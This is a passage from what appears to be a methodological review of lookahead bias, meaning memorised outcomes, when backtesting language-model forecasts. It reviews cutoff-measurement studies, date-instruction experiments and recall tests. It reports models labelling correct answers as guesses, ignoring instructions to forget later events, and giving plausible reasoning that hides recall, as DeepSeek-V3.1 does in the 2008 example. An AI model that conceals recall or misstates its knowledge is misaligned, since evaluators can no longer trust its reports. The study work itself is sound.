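|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
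| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main pretraining ended in early 2023 and that later training added more limited data. But at least a dozen models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023. The developers are unlikely to have all changed their training data at the same point, so the questions may have become harder. Grok-4's score stayed high until late 2024, perhaps because it was strong enough to answer the harder questions. The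 final drops differ between models, so they are better evidence of where each model's knowledge ends.

Jia used a narrower test, asking models up to 20 times which way a market moved after a given month. The prompt contained only the date. The measured cutoff was the last month for which a model's tendency to recall an outcome stayed above 10 percent. Jia left out three small models because their answers were no more accurate than guesses. For the other twelve, the measured cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025.

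Seven of the twelve models had a stated cutoff to compare with the measured one. Five measured cutoffs were three to eight months earlier than stated, and Llama 3.1 70B's matched exactly. GPT-5.4-mini's was one month later, which is within the error of the method. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was seven or eight months earlier, which agrees well with Pęzik and colleagues' final drop in June 2024. However, the measured cutoffs depend partly on the sampling settings. One moved by four months when Jia made the models' sampling less random.

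A measured cutoff could be earlier than the stated one even if the stated one is correct, because reports of an event take time to accumulate. The model may do badly on questions about the last months before its cutoff, but it has still trained on some reports of what happened then.

The most recent measurements come from an August blog post, *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026). Shankar made a quiz with eight options per question from Wikipedia's day-by-day lists of events and located the middle of each model's decline in accuracy. Shankar estimates that the knowledge of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards ends around late December 2025, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family around late February 2026.

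Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for the later models Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic later gave the same month for Fable 5.2. Shankar's quiz does not cover these models, so it can't be used to check those dates.

### How later facts could get past a stated cutoff

In most of these tests, a model's knowledge ends at or before its stated cutoff. This is inconvenient for users who want current answers, but not a problem for an evaluator whose questions start after the stated cutoff. Knowledge from after that date would spoil the evaluation.

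The most obvious source of knowledge from after a model's stated cutoff is later training. After pretraining, developers train a model further on selected documents, sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. A stated cutoff that describes only the pretraining text would not account for any later facts in this material. Zhang and Stadie assume in their audits that stated cutoffs cover all the training data and that no fine-tuning on later text took place.

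Lopez-Lira and colleagues see little risk that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, extends its knowledge to later events. They write in a footnote that there is "no evidence" of this. Their results for GPT-4o fit this view, since its recall of economic figures fell sharply after its stated cutoff. The view is also plausible because a rating of an answer contains little information about recent events.

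But the footnote concerns only one kind of later training. Training on documents can add outcomes, as Zhang and Stadie showed by planting some in a pretrained model. Pęzik and colleagues' results may include a real example. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell at its stated cutoff in September 2021 and again in April 2022, which suggests that it had some knowledge of the seven months in between. This is weak evidence, since a run of easy questions could produce the same pattern, and the test can't identify which stage of training supplied the knowledge.

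Claude Opus 5 is an example of the opposite. Its stated cutoff is May 2026, a date that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* also gives, yet Shankar found that it did no better on the quiz than earlier models with January 2026 cutoffs, whether the questions were about news or versions of programming packages. Perhaps the text from the last few months was used only in fine-tuning and left few facts in the model, which would support Lopez-Lira and colleagues. The quiz can't confirm this, and a model might have retained a few major events without scoring noticeably higher.

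Text written by newer models is another possible source. Shankar describes how developers "distill" a large model into smaller ones, which involves training the small models on the large one's output. If the large model has a later cutoff, its output could contain facts from after the small model's web text ends. Such facts can get through a filter, as the statement about React 18 did in the tuning data for the PIT models. Measuring how often this happens in leading models would require access to their fine-tuning data.

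Edited web pages are mainly a problem for models whose developers select text by publication date, as some developers of point-in-time models do. If a model's stated cutoff is the date of its last web crawl, the crawled pages can't include edits made after the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues documented the reverse problem, old versions of pages in new crawls, but did not measure how often later edits appear under earlier dates.

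A developer could also replace a model without changing the name customers use for it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, and they excluded one model because they could not verify which model was answering. Jia treats every new audit of a model under changed settings as a separate result. These precautions are sensible, but neither study documents an update that added later facts.

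Finally, facts from after a model's training data ends can reach it through its prompt or through search. Willison (2026) reproduces standing instructions in which Anthropic tells Claude that two models were suspended in June 2026 and that this happened after its training data ended. Jia found that some models released in 2026 search for information unless the user turns this off. An evaluator can prevent both problems by controlling the prompt and the tools, but facts learned in training stay in the weights.

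### Financial facts and models' claims to know them

Qian and colleagues' benchmark, FinDendro, tests both a model's knowledge and its claims about that knowledge. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from January 1999 to September 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic figures, 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 record whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or held its interest rate in a given month. The correct answer is always the value published at the time, not a later revision.

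Each question about a number offers four values, spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For inflation in June 2023, the choices are 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 percent, and the right answer is 3.0. Repeating the previous month's figure would often give the right answer, so Qian and colleagues exclude the 47 percent of numerical facts for which it does. The interest rate stayed the same in 78 percent of months, so they calculate accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months and average the three. Always answering "unchanged" then scores only one-third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which blind guessing would score about 27 percent.

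To locate the end of a model's knowledge, Qian and colleagues compare its accuracy over time with its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. If B is that earlier accuracy and C is the accuracy of guessing, the threshold is

T = C + ½(B − C)

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its average accuracy over two quarters stays above a threshold, T, which depends on its accuracy on the 2015–2020 facts. For example, a model that scored 67 percent on those facts would have a threshold of 47 percent.

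Another prompt lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. The table compares the models' choices on this prompt with their accuracy on the plain questions.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it disclaims | Knowledge ends | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
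| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38 percent of all 2,226 facts. The two figures cover different sets of facts, so they are not strictly comparable. It correctly answered 61 percent of the facts it said it did not know. That figure understates the problem for a backtest because it includes facts from after the end of the model's knowledge, all of which it said it did not know and only a third of which it got right. Among the earlier controlled facts, it said it did not know 46 percent, and it answered 75 percent of those correctly.

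The gap was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59 percent of the time and claimed knowledge 5 percent of the time. It picked the correct closing price for Intel in January 2021, $55.51, and labelled it a guess. The label may be reasonable, because picking a price from a list is easier than recalling it unprompted and can take only a slight preference for the right value, but even a slight preference is enough to improve a forecast.

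An evaluator therefore can't remove the facts a model claims to know and assume it doesn't know the rest. The claims are still somewhat informative, because all four models in the table were more accurate on facts they claimed to know than on other facts from the same period. Smaller models instead claim to know more than they do. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71 percent of the facts but got 36 percent of the controlled ones right.

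Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, but its output still included claims to know facts until early 2023. The exact boundary depends on the threshold, although setting it at a third of the distance between B and C instead of half moved the boundary for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most one calendar quarter.

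### What a fall to chance leaves open

For most forecasting questions, it would be a mistake to start Llama-3.3-70B's backtest in late 2021 instead of 2024, even though the earlier start would add about two years of test data. That start date follows from the reasoning of Qian and colleagues, who call stated cutoffs "generally conservative" and recommend backtesting only after a measured boundary, with a margin for error.

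FinDendro tests models on precise numbers, which are among the harder things to memorise. Relatively few documents give a company's closing price on the last trading day of a month, while far more report the result of a presidential election or the start of a war. So a model can get every price from 2022 wrong and still correctly name the winners of that year's elections.

Pęzik and colleagues' news questions show this difference in the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. It averaged 1.41 out of 2 on news up to February 2023, and its knowledge of the news did not drop sharply until September 2023. FinDendro's measure put the end of its knowledge more than two years earlier. In Jia's test, the closely related Llama 3.1 70B recalled market movements up to December 2023. A backtest of political forecasts starting in late 2021 would probably include many outcomes the model had memorised.

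Qian and colleagues' results for small point-in-time models also show that a score near chance on facts from a period can't establish that a model had no training text from that period. These models, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022, scored between 25 and 30 percent on the controlled facts both before and after their cutoffs, although their training text certainly covered the earlier period.

A score above chance also doesn't prove that a model learned later facts. When Qian and colleagues added a past date to the prompt, GPT-5 was right about 39 percent of the controlled facts from after its measured boundary. Those answers might reflect leftover knowledge or good guesses, since the controls remove only the simplest way of extrapolating from earlier figures.

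GPT-5.5 shows why the difference between measured and stated cutoffs matters. Jia measured its cutoff as June 2025, six months before the stated one, but Zhang and Stadie found that its forecasting errors jumped at the stated cutoff in December. If memory caused that jump, the model had retained outcomes from months in which Jia found almost no recall, and an evaluator who started testing in July would have included those outcomes.

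A measured cutoff is therefore a good reason to start a test later than the stated cutoff, but a poor reason to start it earlier. The questions used to measure it should resemble those in the backtest and cover well-known events as well as obscure figures. For a model with downloadable weights, Pęzik and colleagues point to the release date as a firmer limit, because the weights can't contain information about events that happened after their release. They consider the release date less reliable for models available only through a developer's servers.

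## Whether a model told to ignore later events does so

An evaluator who wants to backtest a model on events from before its training cutoff can tell it to answer as if it were an earlier date. This instruction takes a sentence or two and can be given to any commercial model. In the test with a false cutoff of 2010, GPT-4o still gave accurate growth figures for later years, and Gao and colleagues cite that work as evidence that instructions don't prevent recall. But the prompt also asked the model to recall information, and studies that asked other kinds of question got very different results.

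### Facts, meanings and consequences

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* describes 1,667 questions whose answers changed at a known time. The researchers told each model that its memory ended before the change and checked whether it gave the earlier answer. Plain facts, such as who is president of the United States, are the subject of 675 questions. Another 303 are about the meaning of a word. As of 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the ticking of a clock. The other 689 are about consequences of later events, such as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, asked as of 2018. The pandemic delayed the Games until 2021, but the expected answer as of 2018 is 2020.

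On average, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5 percent of the facts, 70 percent of the word meanings and 19.2 percent of the consequences. A question about the president makes it obvious which fact the model should ignore. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to work out that the answer "2021" depends on it.

The 70 percent is less impressive than it looks. The researchers measured how similar each definition was to the old and the new meaning, and calculated

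similarity to old / (similarity to old + similarity to new)

They counted any rise in this ratio as a success, however small. Random rewording would raise it about half the time.

The 19.2 percent is not very stable either. With one version of the instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 14 percent of the consequences, but it succeeded on 57 percent when Asai and colleagues used the same instruction with questions from the same set. They had kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without the instruction. This may explain part of the difference, because a model that already answers "2020" without the instruction has nothing to change. They also offered four options instead of two, which gave the model more ways to change its answer, but it still chose the intended one 51 percent of the time.

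### Forecasts made under an instruction

Backtests usually score the probability a model gives, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team that developed FinCAD) tested whether telling a model to ignore later events works for forecasts of this kind. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, they gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, April 2024, and about 275 after the latest, January 2025. The models had to simulate ignorance only on the earlier questions, because the later ones resolved after their training cutoffs. Li and colleagues argue that the models should do equally well on both sets if the instruction works.

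The paper gives rounded average Brier scores of 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. These seem to be scores without the instruction, although a table labels them otherwise. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap, which would raise the first score to about 0.17. The effect varied a lot by subject, from 91 percent for business questions to 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy press coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress.

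They also asked the models to write out their reasoning, hoping this would help them keep to the date. With the instruction in place, writing out the reasoning made little difference to the scores. GPT-4o then checked the written reasoning on the earlier questions and found no fact from after January 2023 in more than 98 percent of cases. Human readers agreed with 94 percent of a sample of 36 verdicts. Even so, the forecasts on the earlier questions remained better than those on the later ones.

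A single example rarely shows whether a model used its memory. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that past conflicts suggested a chance of 10 to 20 percent, then forecast 4 percent. Memory could explain the lower number, but so could a sensible reading of the war in early 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash openly used later events when asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023. It wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified, though neither had done so by January 2023, and forecast 100 percent. The audit suggests that such open violations are rare, so an evaluator who finds nothing wrong in the reasoning has learned little about whether the forecast relied on memory.

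### Why reasoning models look better in one study and worse in the other

Some models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, these models were much better at ignoring later events. The table gives success rates with the first version of the instruction.

| Model | Reasoning model | Facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
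|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 84% | 67% | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 90% | 57% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | No | 86% | 75% | 14% |

Li and colleagues found the opposite. When models were told to ignore later events, the average gap between earlier and later questions was 0.086 for three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt also asked for written reasoning, the gaps rose to 0.097 and 0.067.

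The first study counted changed answers, and a model can use its memory to find the answer the evaluator wants. If it recalls that the pandemic delayed the Games, it can work out that someone in 2018 would have expected them in 2020. A model that reasons at length should be good at this. The second study used forecasting questions. To simulate ignorance on those, the model would have to produce the probability it would have given without the memory, and it can't infer that probability from the outcome.

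A model can also change its answer and still keep a large advantage from having memorised the outcome. Suppose an event happened, and an honest forecast would have been 30 percent. The model gives 95 percent without the instruction to ignore later events and 45 percent with it. The first study would count this as a success because the answer changed from "yes" to "no". But the model's Brier score with the instruction is 0.30, which is better than the honest forecast's 0.49.

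The second finding is the weaker of the two. It rests on a comparison of three models with six, and the difference between the groups is only about 0.02. The reasoning models may also have memorised more outcomes to begin with, so they could suppress just as large a share and still have more left. The grouping is also doubtful, because OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as reasoning models but Li and colleagues put both in the other group.

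### Is the remaining gap memory?

Li and colleagues take a gap of zero to show that the instruction works, but a model that followed it perfectly would probably still do worse on the later questions. It would use only knowledge up to January 2023, so it would be forecasting events up to about 15 months away in the first group and more than two years away in the second. The later questions would be harder unless the text of each question supplied more recent information.

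Human forecasters did about equally well on the two groups, with Metaculus users scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones in the first two weeks after each question opened. This makes it unlikely that the later questions were inherently harder. But those users could read the news at the time, so their scores don't show how hard the questions were for someone whose information stopped in January 2023.

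Recency could also explain the gap, as in every before-and-after comparison. The instruction is meant to exclude background knowledge from after January 2023 as well as outcomes. A gap caused by recency would therefore still show that the model had not followed the instruction, but not that it had recalled outcomes.

Li and colleagues try to answer such objections by comparing two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, which they take to have a cutoff around the end of that year, scored 0.136. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1's score hardly changed, at 0.21, while DeepSeek's worsened by about 0.09, to 0.23.

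Comparing GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek is close to the comparison with a clean model that Zhang and Stadie recommend. It controls well for question difficulty, since both models answered the same questions, but less well for recency. Li and colleagues point out that both cutoffs were one to three months from the questions' resolution, but the cutoffs were on opposite sides of it. GPT-5.1's training text ended before the events, while DeepSeek's supposedly continued past them and so included the news of the preceding weeks as well as the outcomes. The comparison can't separate the effect of that news from the effect of the outcomes.

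The contrast with GPT-5 also depends on DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff, which is unpublished. Li and colleagues give it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. Judged by the FinDendro facts, DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge ended in the same quarter as GPT-5's, which makes the contrast less clear, though DeepSeek-V3.2 may still have memorised bigger events from later that year.

One more result is better explained by memory than by background knowledge. GPT-5.1's quarterly scores worsened by about 0.13 at its own cutoff, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at its supposed cutoff a few months later. Background knowledge should fade more gradually, although a few months of fading could look like a jump in quarterly averages. The study is good evidence that models continue to use knowledge from after the date in the instruction, but the 48 percent figure depends too much on the study's design to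 measure how much memory an instruction removes.

### Writing down the date first

Date instructions work better when the model first writes down its date limit and the relevant facts. Asai and colleagues began with an ordinary instruction telling the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it had never learned anything later. They then asked it for one short sentence restating this limit, another giving relevant facts and their years, and then the answer. They call the first two steps self-recall and question-recall.

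The table shows how often each model chose the intended answer to questions about consequences.

| Model | Instruction alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The recall steps, which add only two sentences, raised success on plain facts by about 10 percentage points or more for Llama and GPT-4o but slightly lowered it for gpt-oss-120b. They made little difference on word meanings.

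Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning does badly because it brings up later facts. In one example, the instruction placed the end of the model's memory in 2004, and the question was when YouTube's Partner Program launched. Reasoning step by step, the model wrote that YouTube began in 2005 and launched the programme in 2007, and it answered "2007". With the recall steps it chose the intended answer, "never launched". (This seems to conflict with DeepSeek-R1's good results, but a prompt that asks for steps is different from training a model to reason.)

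The YouTube question also shows a weakness of the test, because the model can choose "never launched" to fit the role it has to play, without making a forecast. Nobody in 2004 could have had a view on a programme run by a company that did not yet exist. In another example, the model gave the date in June 2021 on which El Salvador's legislature made Bitcoin legal tender. It then wrote that it had no information from after 2020 and answered "no", which counts as a success.

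Asai and colleagues also built a set of 900 wars, battles and other historical events, going back to the thirteenth century. They told Llama-3.3-70B to answer as of a date up to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The recall steps raised the average success rate from 72.0 to 89.5 percent, with improvements at every distance from the event. The right answer was always "no", so a prompt that made the model deny every event would have scored 100 percent. Including events from before the date, for which the right answer is "yes", would have exposed such a prompt.

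Results from recall-based prompting are still the best evidence that the wording of a date instruction matters. An evaluator who has to use such an instruction has good reason to add the two sentences. But Asai and colleagues scored only chosen answers and definitions, so their results don't show that probabilities would move closer to an honest forecast. They also say that the method cannot guarantee real forgetting.

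### The same figures with a different date

A direct test of a forecast would compare it with what the model would have said without its memory. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, instead give a model the same economic figures twice, once with the real date and once with a date in 2030, and compare the forecasts.

One pair of prompts gives the model a Federal Reserve interest rate of 3.0 percent, growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent, and asks it to forecast the interest rate a year ahead. One prompt gives the date as May 2005 and the other as February 2030. Both tell the model not to use any knowledge from after May 2002 except these figures. A model that obeys has no other information about 2005 or 2030, so its two forecasts should be the same.

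Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, each time with a limit three years before the real date. They collected 100 forecasts per prompt and measured the difference between the two sets as

D = the largest value of |F_real(x) − F_fake(x)|

where F(x) is the share of forecasts at or below x. They then shuffled the forecasts between the two sets thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a D. Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates.

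The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 combine weak growth of 0.8 percent with inflation of 3.7 percent and an interest rate of 1 percent. All three models gave lower forecasts with the real date than with the fake one. DeepSeek-V3.1 often wrote that a recession was beginning and justified this from the figures alone, without mentioning the crisis. When the same figures were dated 2030, it considered inflation the greater risk. This is probably the clearest example of reasoning that hides recall, because the explanation for 2008 is quite plausible on its own, and the second prompt shows how the model interpreted the figures when the date gave no clue to what happened next.

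The models' forecasts might also depend on dates for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by giving the models the same figures with various future dates up to 2035. The forecasts varied somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts had a seasonal pattern, but most of the differences were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. A model could also misread the prompt and treat the forecast date as its knowledge cutoff.

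A model can fail this test without using knowledge of events after the forecast date. In a sample of the models' answers for November 2008 and May 2021, Eliseev and Seleznev found few references to such events. Most of the knowledge they were supposed to ignore came from the three years before the forecast date. An ordinary backtest would allow a model to know about the financial crisis in November 2008, because a real forecaster would have known about it then. But the models ignored the limit they were given, so it is reasonable to doubt that they would respect a later one.

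A second test used the forecast date itself as the limit. The models failed again, but this result is harder to interpret. An honest forecaster would treat figures from November 2008 differently from the same figures dated 2030, because the first date comes with a crisis and the second with no context. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore take the difference as a sign that the models used either later facts or this extra context, which a model would lack in a live forecast. The written answers include at least one clear use of later facts, a Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 that referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

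### Answers, reasons and probabilities

Instructions most easily change a model's stated answer and what it claims to know. Nie found that putting a past date in the prompt removed most claims of knowledge but left accuracy unchanged.

An instruction also changes the reasons a model gives, though less reliably than Li and colleagues' audit suggests. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's reasons into single claims and looked up when each became public. They then reran the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one moved the prediction. If φᵢ is the influence of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 for a claim from after the as-of date and 0 otherwise, the share of influence that comes from later facts is

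Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

With only a date instruction, this share was between 1.0 and 5.2 percent for three models on 1,942 general forecasting questions. Qwen3.5-35B did much worse on more specialised tasks, with 11.7 percent for Supreme Court cases, 26.0 percent for ranking stocks over the first months of the pandemic, and 58.5 percent for predicting basketball players' salaries. An instruction that keeps later information out of the reasoning on one task may therefore not do so on another.

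Zhang and colleagues also had the models review their own reasoning for later facts. On the share rankings, this cut Qwen's figure from 26.0 to 10.3 percent, and its performance fell from 0.704 to 0.602, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On this task, then, much of the advantage came through later facts that the model wrote down. On the general questions, the review cut the figure from 5.2 to 1.6 percent, but accuracy, defined as one minus the Brier score, fell only from 80.5 to 79.9 percent. The later facts may have hardly mattered there, or the model may still have used them without writing them down, and checking only written claims cannot distinguish between these explanations.

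Telling a model to ignore later events can even move its decisions in the wrong direction. When Li and colleagues strengthened the instruction not to look ahead in the FinCAD experiments, risk-adjusted returns rose for seven of the eleven models in the 2010–2020 backtest. Each model was run only once, so some of this is probably noise, but one would expect returns to fall if the instruction made models forget useful information.

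In a backtest scored on probabilities, an instruction to ignore later events matters only for its effect on the probability, and it seems to achieve only part of what the evaluator wants. It can move a forecast away from the remembered outcome, but nobody can tell from the answer how far the forecast moved or how far it should have moved. A date instruction is still useful for telling the model which date to forecast from, but it doesn't justify treating events from before the training cutoff as unseen.

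## Which tests can tell recall from forecasting skill

Since a date instruction doesn't reliably keep memory out of a forecast, researchers have looked for signs that memory played a part. One sign is a word that did not exist on the as-of date. Another is that forecasts are better when the model can also recall the outcome without evidence. Most of these tests check whether memory played a part but don't measure how much it improved the score, which Zhang and Stadie's estimators do by comparing scores around a cutoff or with a clean model. The tests are also much better at detecting that a model used later facts than at showing that it didn't.

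### Predicting what nobody could have predicted

No analyst could have warned a company about COVID-19 in the autumn of 2019, so Sarkar and Vafa used earnings calls from that period to test Llama 2 70B. They took 1,000 calls from September to November 2019, gave the model the opening of each call with the company's name and the date, and asked it to predict the company's risks in 2020. They instructed the model to consider only information up to the call, but 6.8 percent of the answers contained "COVID-19". One of these answers, about a September call by the video-conferencing company Zoom, also mentioned a shift to remote work.

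They then searched for less specific signs and compared the answers with predictions for 2019 based on calls from autumn 2018. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0 percent of the predictions for 2020 and 2.2 percent of those for 2019. With "supply chain" added to the list, the figures were 26.6 and 19.7 percent. Companies had other reasons to worry about supply chains in 2019, including tariffs, so this last difference is weaker evidence of recall than the name "COVID-19", which forecasting skill cannot explain.

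The reasoning behind the test is easier to see with a little notation. Write an outcome as

Y = μ + ε

where μ is the best forecast anyone could make from the permitted information and ε is the part that nobody could predict. Sarkar and Vafa define lookahead bias as a correlation between the model's forecast and ε. Usually this definition is of no practical use, since nobody knows μ and so nobody can calculate ε. But if an event is effectively a coin toss, any success beyond 50 percent must come from ε.

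Very close elections are a standard example. Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2 the biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022, and asked who was more likely to win. In races decided by 0.5 to 2 percent of the vote, the model picked the winner 70 to 80 percent of the time.

This result is less secure than the one about COVID-19, because the prompt may have contained the election result. The biographies were downloaded after the elections from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. A biography updated since then might say that the candidate had taken office, and the paper doesn't describe removing such statements. The 2022 races could have served as a check, because the pretraining text of the model version used ended in September 2022, two months before the vote. High accuracy on those races would have suggested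 that the model got the results from the biographies and not from its weights, but the paper reports accuracy by margin of victory and not by year.

A model that passes such a test may still have memorised a lot. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers with the instruction to use only earlier information, and in 12.2 percent without it. The model had the same weights in both cases, so it had memorised just as much when it mentioned COVID-19 less often. There are also few events that everyone agrees were unpredictable, and a model's behaviour on those is weak evidence about its forecasts of ordinary events.

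Sarkar and Vafa describe another kind of leak, which involves no memorised outcomes. Suppose a developer trains a model only on text from before the as-of date, but selects only articles about companies that still exist today. Small companies that did badly are more likely to have closed, so the training text makes small companies look more successful than they were. The model's forecasts would then be too optimistic, but no recall probe would detect the leak.

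### Whether forecasts improve where recall is stronger

Most events in a backtest are partly predictable. Gao and colleagues therefore test whether a model forecasts better when it also has a stronger memory of the outcome. Their measure of memory, Lookahead Propensity or LAP, comes from the recall probe with only a company and a date:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP is near 1 if the model gives a direction, as it did for Kodak on 29 July 2020, and near 0 if it answers "unknown".

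In the first version of the paper, LAP measured how familiar the headline was to the model, which is an indirect way to detect memory of the outcome. A familiar headline suggests that the model was trained on the news, but Gao and colleagues had to assume that it was also trained on what happened to the share price afterwards. The recall probe tests for memory of the price movement itself.

A model can strongly favour one direction and be wrong, so the researchers first checked that its answers contained information about returns. They calculated P(up) − P(down) for each headline and compared it with the next day's return. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, a one-point increase in this difference was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. They found no relation in the other half. Since the probe contains no news, this is fairly good evidence that the model had memorised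 something about those days.

The next step is to find out whether the memory affects forecasts made from the headlines. If S is the model's verdict on a headline (1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad), the regression is

return = company effect + date effect + φS + η·LAP + δ(S × LAP) + error

The coefficient φ is the predictive value of the verdict when the model recalls nothing. The coefficient δ is the extra predictive value when recall is complete, and a positive δ indicates lookahead bias. Gao and colleagues ran the same regression on forecasts of capital spending, for which the model read part of an earnings call and predicted whether the company would invest more. The table shows returns in percentage points and capital spending as a percentage of the company's assets.

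| | Next-day share return | Capital spending two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2006–2020 |
| Observations | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Value of a one-step better verdict, ignoring LAP | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| Value when LAP is 0 (φ) | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Extra value when LAP is 1 (δ) | 0.162 | 0.512 |
| t-statistic of δ | 3.64 | 2.01 |

A verdict on a headline had more than twice as much predictive value when the model was sure it recalled the outcome (0.303) as when it recalled nothing (0.141). A rise of one standard deviation in LAP increased a verdict's predictive value by about 32 percent for returns and 12 percent for capital spending. The capital spending result only just meets the usual standard for significance, a t-statistic of about 2. The model's confidence in its verdict doesn't explain the result for returns, since δ hardly changed when the researchers added confidence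 to the regression.

But differences between years could explain some of it. The model's average LAP was much higher in 2020 than in 2022, and share prices also moved unusually far in 2020. When prices move further, a correct "good" is followed by a larger gain, whether or not the model remembers the outcome. The date effects remove the average return on each day, but they do not adjust for prices reacting more strongly to news. The results for 2024 suggest that this matters. In that year, a verdict one step better went with a return 0.436 percentage points higher, twice the average for the training period, although the model could not have memorised any of the outcomes.

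Gao and colleagues use 2024 as a control and find no significant δ (t = 1.06), as they would expect if memory caused the earlier result. This control is weak because LAP averaged about seven millionths in 2024 and hardly varied, so the regression could not have found a relation of either kind. The control in the first version of the paper was stronger in this respect, because it measured how familiar a headline looked, which can vary even after the cutoff. With that measure and Llama 2, the interaction was positive in the training period and slightly negative in later data. A regression that let the value of a verdict differ between calm and volatile periods would answer the objection more directly.

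In the control for capital spending, the model's answers to the recall probe predicted companies' spending even after the training cutoff (t = 2.98), when there was nothing to recall. This regression compared companies within an industry, because there were too few quarters to compare each company with its own average. The tiny probabilities in the model's answers may therefore reflect which companies generally invest a lot. The main regressions avoid this problem by comparing each company with itself, but the result shows that answers to a recall probe can reflect more than recall.

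The test can also miss memory, especially strong memory. Gao and colleagues assume that a contaminated forecast equals the honest forecast plus γ × LAP × ε, where γ is the extent to which recall reaches the forecast. If V is the variance of the honest forecast and E the variance of ε, the slope of outcomes on forecasts is

slope = (V + γ·LAP·E) / (V + γ²·LAP²·E)

The slope is 1 for an honest forecast, because the forecast is then μ. Faint memory raises the slope, because it moves the forecast toward the outcome but not far enough. With perfect recall, the forecast equals the outcome and the slope is 1 again. If an honest forecast could explain about 1 percent of the variation in returns, E is 100 times V. The slope then peaks at about 5.5 when γ × LAP is 0.09, and falls to about 2 when that product is 0.5. Over most of the range, stronger memory weakens the effect that the test is designed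 to detect.

The model's verdicts take only three values, so the formula is only a rough guide to the results for headlines. Gao and colleagues' test requires that the slope not fall as LAP rises, and they recommend checking this by estimating the slope separately at different levels of LAP. A positive δ is therefore some evidence of memory, but a δ of zero doesn't rule it out. Jia ran a related regression on several models and found a significantly positive interaction for Kimi K2.6 and a significantly negative one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Jia's version, the sign reflects whether recall helps more with optimistic or pessimistic forecasts, so the sign alone doesn't show whether a model is using memory.

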